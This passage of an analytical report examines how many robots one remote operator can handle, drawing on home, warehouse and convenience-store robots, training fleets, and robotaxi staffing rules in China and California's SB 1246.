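Public evidence suggests that NEO's hardware is improving faster than its autonomy. Vargas (2026) reported in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's new hands can sense touch and control their force, but that the robot still lacked reliable autonomy for everyday chores. Better hands might save operator time, because an operator who drops fewer things finishes chores sooner.

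Owners schedule sessions in an app (Fortune, 2025), so much of the work comes by appointment instead of through a queue. Each operator handles only one robot during a session, but appointments let 1X keep its operators busy without making robots wait. Suppose 1,000 robots each get one hour of teleoperation a day. If the sessions are spread evenly over 12 hours, the company needs about 83 operators on duty, or one for every 12 robots. If half the sessions fall within the same four evening hours, it needs 125 operators on duty then, or one for every eight robots.

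NEO's price leaves little money for operators. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. At $30 an hour for an operator, an hour of teleoperation a day would cost about $900 a month. The whole subscription would pay for about 33 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. At $10 an hour, it would pay for an hour and 40 minutes a day. 1X therefore needs cheap operators, owners who book few sessions, or a robot that soon learns the chores.

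The Robot Report suggests a different business, in which the company openly sells remote labour and workers operate robots in homes, hotels and care facilities. The ratio would stay close to one operator per robot, so any saving would have to come from lower wages and less travel. Fortune puts a human housekeeper's visit at about $170 to $220, which would buy six or seven hours of teleoperation at $30 an hour. Whether that saves money depends on how much slower the robot is than a person.

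### What other humanoid makers disclose

Videos are a poor guide to how much help humanoids need. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) reviewed ten videos from humanoid makers in October. The American company Figure stated in all three of its videos that the robot was acting by itself. AGIBOT labelled only part of the footage in its video. Unitree, Boston Dynamics and UBTECH didn't say in their five videos whether the robot was acting by itself, and Token Runner didn't check the label on the tenth video, from 1X. Even an accurate "autonomous" label doesn't show how long the robot usually runs before it needs help, or how many attempts the company filmed.

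Few humanoids seem to do enough paid work to produce good figures. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility Robotics, which has one of the industry's longest commercial records, had three robots at its flagship customer and revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand were working. Most of the others were for entertainment.

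Laboratory tests often report the share of successful attempts instead of the time between interventions. In 2023, Mandlekar and colleagues trained a real robot arm that completed a coffee-making task in 74% of attempts. If a robot with that success rate made an attempt every two minutes and needed five minutes of teleoperation after each failure, it would fail about every eight minutes, and one operator could handle only two or three such robots. At a 99% success rate, each robot would fail about every 200 minutes, and one operator could handle up to 41. Newer software may do much better than 74%, but a company would need a success rate well above 90% to reach a ratio similar to a robotaxi company's.

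### Six seconds of help in a warehouse

Plus One Robotics, an American company, supplies software for robot arms that pick up parcels. Its *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief* says that its remote operators, called crew chiefs, can each control "20 or more robots simultaneously". This is the company's description of what one person can do, not a measured average.

According to Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy*, the robot sends a request when its software's confidence in its next pick falls below a threshold. The crew chief sees a still picture and might click "Empty" if a container has nothing left in it, or point to the parcel the robot should take next. The robot's own software then moves the arm. This is remote assistance, even though the robot handles objects, and the crew chief's job is much closer to a Waymo agent's than to a NEO operator's.

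Erik Nieves, the company's chief executive, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that each intervention usually takes about six seconds and that the arms have to make at least 25 picks a minute. At those speeds, a robot that runs alone for less than two minutes between requests is good enough for a high ratio:

fan-out = (114 seconds + 6 seconds) / 6 seconds = 20 robots

The robot makes about 50 picks in two minutes. If each intervention took five minutes of teleoperation, the robot would have to run for 95 minutes, or nearly 2,400 picks, between interventions for one operator to supervise the same 20 robots. The warehouse ratio is therefore high mainly because each intervention is short, not because the robots rarely need help.

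Part of the reason is that the company keeps difficult cases away from its crew chiefs. In a system for the parcel carrier DHL, when an arm picks up two parcels at once, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a reject bin. A warehouse employee sorts them out while the arm continues with the next parcel. The number of robots per crew chief doesn't include that employee's work. A household robot has nobody nearby to do this work unless the owner does it.

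Nieves doubts that interventions can get much shorter, so operators can only supervise more robots each if the robots request help less often. He also expects that the requests will never stop, because new products and new packaging keep arriving. He thinks a robot that had learned every item in a building would work alone for about two days.

### Fallen cans in convenience stores

The Japanese company Telexistence is a stronger counter-example because its operators do use teleoperation. Its robots restock drinks in convenience stores. If a can falls over or lands in the wrong place, an operator puts on a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arm. Genki Sano, the company's technology chief, said in Microsoft's *Telexistence Deploys AI and Remote-Controlled Robots in 300 Convenience Stores, Utilizing Azure* (2025) that its staff can always finish the job remotely when the software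 fails.

Many of these operators work in Manila for Astro Robotics. Each manages up to 50 robots, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which summarises an article by the news site Rest of World.

The task explains much of this. *One Cool Robot* describes the robot sliding along a rail between the storeroom shelves and the back of the fridge, so it can't fall over or get lost. It handles drinks containers, its surroundings hardly change, and customers stay on the other side of the fridge. It can also wait for help, because the shelf usually still has other drinks on it. The Robot Report says each robot replaces only one to three hours of human work a day, which suggests that many robots are idle for long periods, when they need no help.

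Even so, 50 robots would keep an operator very busy. NVIDIA, whose chips the system uses, reports that the robots restock drinks without help more than 98% of the time and that a busy store needs more than 1,000 drinks a day. If each robot restocked 1,000 drinks a day and failed 2% of the time, 50 robots would have 1,000 failures a day. Operators working one at a time, in shifts around the clock, could spend at most 86 seconds on each. Outsource Accelerator gives a failure rate of about 4%, which would leave 43 seconds. That might be enough time to stand a can upright, but not if most failures came during the day.

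The number of staff also suggests an average below 50 robots per operator. The Rest of World article, as quoted by Human Progress, describes about 60 people in Manila who monitor robots in more than 300 stores day and night. With one robot per store and 50 robots per operator, the company would need six operators on duty and about 25 employees to cover all shifts. If the 60 are the whole staff across all shifts, about 14 are on duty at once, with some 21 robots each. If all 60 work at the same time, each monitors about five. Some of them may do other work, but 50 is probably the maximum per operator rather than the average.

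Telexistence has little reason to raise the average. The operators earn about $250 to $315 a month, so the monthly wages of all 60 come to at most $63 per store. The headsets can also make people feel sick, which may limit how long one person can teleoperate in a shift.

### Training fleets and busy operators

Some companies pay for teleoperation because they want recordings of it. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a teleoperator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. The robot has no neglect time, so the operator-to-robot ratio is one to one.

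Mandlekar and colleagues designed the HITL-TAMP system to collect such recordings faster. One person works with several robots. Each robot does the easy steps by itself and joins a queue when it reaches a step that needs the person. After finishing that step, the person takes the next robot in the queue.

To keep the person busy, the robots have to join the queue at least as fast as the person can clear it. One robot is always with the person, so only the others can join:

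robot's rate × (number of robots − 1) ≥ person's rate

number of robots ≥ 1 + person's rate / robot's rate

With the robots that run for 20 minutes and then need five minutes of help, one person can finish 12 interventions an hour, and each robot produces three requests an hour while it runs. Under HITL-TAMP's rule, the fleet needs at least 1 + 12 / 3 = 5 robots to keep the operator busy. Fan-out is also five, because the ratio of the two rates equals neglect time divided by interaction time. But fan-out is the most robots an operator can handle, while HITL-TAMP's rule gives the fewest that will keep the operator busy.

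The rule can also be adjusted for operators who take breaks. If the operator works 50% of the time, the second term is halved and three robots are enough, since robots queue up during the break. This holds only for short breaks, because the queue stops growing once every robot is in it.

In one study, 15 people each had six simulated robots and ten minutes per task. The table compares the total number of successful demonstrations with the number from ordinary teleoperation of one robot.

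| Task | Ordinary teleoperation | HITL-TAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pod in a coffee machine | 168 | 431 |
| Put a nut on a peg | 166 | 747 |
| Assemble three pieces | 117 | 227 |

People also rated the work as less mentally demanding, at 36 out of 100 compared with 74 for ordinary teleoperation, probably because the software controlled most of the movement and they dealt with one robot at a time. Ten minutes is too short to show how they would feel after a full shift.

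In the simulated coffee task, the person controlled about 15% of the robot's steps, which would allow six or seven robots per operator. With a real arm, the person controlled about 60%, which would allow fewer than two. These ratios leave out the software's planning time and the operator's time switching between robots, but the difference is large enough to make ratios from simulations doubtful.

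A training fleet can let robots wait because its product is the operator's recorded movements. With eight of the robots in the earlier table, the operator is busy 97% of the time, and the 16-minute wait for each robot matters little. A simulated robot uses only some computing power while it waits. In a service fleet, the product is a finished chore, and a 16-minute wait could mean a wet floor or a half-empty dishwasher. A company running a service fleet would choose two or three robots per operator, or pool its operators, and accept that they are sometimes idle.

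1X's experts are supposed to finish the chore and teach NEO at the same time. These aims may conflict, because the most useful training session might repeat a difficult grasp many times, while the owner only wants the laundry done.

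## Should the law fix a ratio?

A fixed legal ratio makes sense for operators who watch or drive vehicles, but it suits remote assistance poorly because it doesn't account for how often the vehicles need help. China's transport ministry limited each remote operator to three robotaxis in 2023. California considered limits of three and then five, but dropped them before Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026. The new law requires companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately, but doesn't specify a number.

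### China's limit of three

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) set a limit of three vehicles per remote safety officer. Fully autonomous taxis may use remote officers instead of one on board if the city government approves and the cars stay within designated areas. "Highly autonomous" taxis still need an officer on board. Read literally, this category includes most of today's robotaxis, so a city that lets them drive without an officer on board is already relaxing the guidelines.

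In its drafting notes for a standard on remote safety officers, the China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025) wrote that officers watch the vehicles and their surroundings during normal operation and may take control when something goes wrong. Three vehicles per officer is a plausible limit for this combination of continuous monitoring and remote driving. Eiheiji uses the same number for its carts.

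Two cities that issued new rules in autumn 2026 kept the limit. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai requires one officer per vehicle in tests and demonstrations, but can approve up to three vehicles per officer. Shanghai also requires companies to send staff to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, allows three vehicles per officer from the start.

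It is unclear how far Chinese cities have relaxed the limit. The AV Market Strategist reported that regulators had loosened it, and Pony.ai says it has reached 20 cars per remote assistant. But neither Shanghai's nor Jiangmen's rules would allow 20 cars per safety officer. Pony.ai's remote assistants may do a different job from safety officers, or some cities may set looser terms for commercial services than for tests.

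In response to the Wuhan stoppage, three ministries told local authorities on 14 April 2026 to inspect their road tests and correct any problems, as Reuters reported in *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). The ministries also planned a three-level system for evaluating the technology's maturity and safety, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, Ministry of Public Security* (2026). Neither measure addressed the number of vehicles per operator.

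### Rules without a number

Neither Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving nor the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a ratio. The German law requires a "technical supervisor" who can deactivate a vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres. The UK Act provides for licensed operators to oversee vehicles that have nobody in charge on board, but leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations.

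Since 2023, Japan has required driverless services to appoint a supervisor, but it does not appear to have a national ratio. In earlier guidelines, the transport ministry told remote monitors to recognise that they had a driver's legal duties. Such duties could limit the ratio even without a legal maximum, because one person can hardly carry them out for dozens of vehicles at once.

California's DMV updated its rules in April 2026 without setting a ratio. The rules have separate requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, as well as the 30-second limit for answering emergency services. The DMV can now reduce the fleet, area or hours of a company that breaks the rules, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the company's permit.

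### How Senate Bill 1246 lost its ratio

Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator from San Jose, wanted a much stricter rule. He introduced the bill on 19 February 2026, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1246* (2026). Two days earlier, Waymo had disclosed how many agents it had on duty. The California branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sponsored the bill.

The requirement for remote staff changed several times:

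| Version | Remote staff required |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | One for every three passenger vehicles |
| May 2026 | One for every five passenger vehicles |
| July 2026 | Enough to respond immediately to all calls and incidents |
| Final law, September 2026 | Enough to respond immediately when someone requests their support, plus communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions |

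If the limits had applied to Waymo's whole fleet, the company would have needed 1,000 agents on duty at three vehicles each, or 600 at five, instead of about 70. In the March version, each breach of the ratio could cost a company $5,000, and three violations of the bill could lead regulators to cut its fleet, according to the California Legislature's analysis for the Senate Judiciary Committee.

The limit was five by 18 May, the date of the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026). The Senate passed that version by 27 votes to 9, but in June an analysis for the Assembly's transportation committee recommended removing the ratio. The analysis called it unreasonable to fix a number in law based on today's vehicles when the technology would keep improving. It also described the $5,000 penalty as too heavy for a new industry and suggested waiting to see how companies handled the 30-second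 rule.

The analysis cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, apparently the Coventry research behind the limit of five vehicles mentioned earlier. People supervised best with five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. With three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and step in. Cortese's original limit might therefore have made continuous monitoring worse. But the study tested people watching vehicles, so it doesn't show how many cars a remote assistant can support.

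The Assembly passed the final version by 65 votes to 11 on 30 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 28 to 7 the next day. CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists the bill as Chapter 1021 of the state's 2026 laws.

### What the final law requires

The new requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it identifies in its own planning. This requirement does not cover staffing. A company with five operators could argue that it will never have more than five sessions at once, however many cars are waiting.

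A separate requirement covers remote staff, who must be able to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which someone requests their support. The only exception is when a wider telecommunications failure disrupts the car's connection.

The law doesn't define "immediately", and if requests arrive at random, no company can guarantee that no request will ever wait. In the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots, about six requests a day would have to wait even with ten operators, twice the usual number, according to the Erlang C formula. Regulators will have to decide how long a wait they can accept.

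The financial penalties don't cover this requirement. Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 if a company fails to send a technician to a stuck car when the law requires it. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

The DMV can't renew a company's permit, or let the company expand where and how its cars drive, unless the company certifies that it meets the remote staffing requirements. Most heavy trucks are exempt from this certification, but not from the staffing requirements.

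The final law also dropped a requirement that companies keep records of how many remote staff they have and how they assign them. Companies will report technicians' response times and their handling of emergencies and stoppages, and the DMV will publish quarterly summaries for each company. Those figures won't be enough to calculate a ratio or show how long cars usually wait for remote assistance.

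Remote drivers must be in the United States and have a licence valid in California. Remote assistants don't have to meet either condition, so Waymo can keep its agents in the Philippines.

### The case for a number

In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, Senator Dave Cortese's office said he wanted to end the practice of "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles with no accountability". He argued that police and firefighters can't wait for understaffed remote teams. SEIU pointed to the long hold times for emergency dispatchers during the San Francisco blackout.

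A strict ratio would help in an emergency such as a blackout. At five robots per operator, the hypothetical fleet would have 20 operators instead of five. Even if the blackout tripled each robot's request rate, hardly any robots would have to wait. The company also couldn't save money by cutting its reserve staff in quiet months.

An inspector could check a ratio without access to the company's software or request records. But the law would have to define which vehicles count. With a limit of five vehicles per agent, Waymo would need 600 agents if the law counted its whole fleet, but about 318 if it counted only the cars on the road.

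SEIU also wants to protect jobs. It argues that because driverless cars replace American workers, the new jobs they create, including remote assistance, should be in the United States. A ratio would guarantee a minimum number of these jobs, but keeping them in the country would require a separate rule. Passengers might have to pay for the extra staff. With the wages and mileage used earlier, operators would cost 50 cents per paid mile at five vehicles each, compared with 12.5 cents at 20.

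Some of the bill's supporters emphasised provisions other than the ratio. The firefighters' union praised the licence requirement, the quick removal of blocked vehicles and the manual controls. California's cities still supported the bill after the ratio was removed. In August, their lobbyist wrote in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026) that the bill would help first responders deal with emergencies involving driverless cars.

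### The case against a number

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that the ratio ignored how often vehicles request help per hour, trip or mile. In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), it also criticised the bill for setting the same ratio for remote drivers and remote assistants. The companies made a similar objection to using one ratio for both jobs.

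They are right that one number can't suit both jobs. Five cars per operator could be too many if each car needs remote driving for a quarter of its time in service, but far too few if each car sends one question an hour that takes two minutes to answer. In the second case, the 20 operators in the hypothetical fleet would be busy only 17% of the time, and very low workloads can also harm performance.

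A fixed ratio also weakens the incentive to improve the cars. If better software halved the request rate, the company would still need as many operators. It might make the improvement anyway to avoid delays, but it wouldn't save on wages.

The companies also wanted legislators to wait to see how the 30-second rule worked. This argument is weaker, because the rule covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from cars. A company could use a separate telephone team to answer every call in time while its cars wait much longer for remote assistance.

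### Three rules tested on one fleet

Regulators could instead limit how long robots wait, or test whether a company can handle an emergency. Suppose a city is considering three rules for robot fleets:

- **Fixed ratio:** no more than 20 robots per operator.
- **Waiting limit:** no more than 2% of requests in a month may wait over five minutes.
- **Surge test:** if each robot's request rate triples, no more than ten robots may be waiting at once after the queue has settled.

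The table applies these rules to the hypothetical fleet of 100 robots under four arrangements. Each request takes two minutes to handle. The normal waits come from Erlang C, and the surge figures come from the finite-fleet model.

| Arrangement | Robots per operator | Normal requests waiting over 5 minutes | Robots waiting in the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: five operators, one request per robot per hour | 20 | 0.5% | 45 |
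| B: five operators, 1.35 requests per robot per hour; withdraws half the robots in a surge | 20 | 22% | 9 |
| C: three operators, one request per robot every two hours; withdraws half the robots in a surge | 33 | 1.1% | 1 |
| D: 20 operators, one request per robot per hour | 5 | Almost none | Almost none |

The fixed ratio would rule out only C, whose robots need the least help and rarely wait long. It would allow B, where more than a fifth of requests normally wait over five minutes, and A, where almost half the robots would be waiting in a surge.

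B would exceed the waiting limit, but A would meet it despite its weakness. A normally receives about 72,000 requests a month, so even if every request during a five-hour blackout waited more than five minutes, the share of requests that waited that long would stay below 2% for the month. A regulator would need a separate limit for each hour or event to detect failures this short.

A would fail the surge test, but B would pass because it could withdraw enough robots in an emergency while still giving poor service on ordinary days. The test also works only for the emergency the regulator has chosen.

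Companies could also meet the waiting limit in harmful ways. Operators might rush their answers, or companies might change their software so that robots take more risks instead of requesting help. A regulator would therefore need to check samples of operators' answers and investigate mistakes by robots that didn't request help. None of the three rules would catch a wrong answer like the one in the Austin school-bus case, or prepare a fleet for a complete loss of contact.

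Only D would comply if the limit were lowered to five robots per operator, as the California Senate proposed. D also meets the other two standards, but it needs 15 more operators on duty than A. A could pass the surge test without hiring anyone if it withdrew half its robots, which would leave about two waiting. The company would lose some trips during the emergency, but it wouldn't have to pay 15 extra operators every hour of the year.
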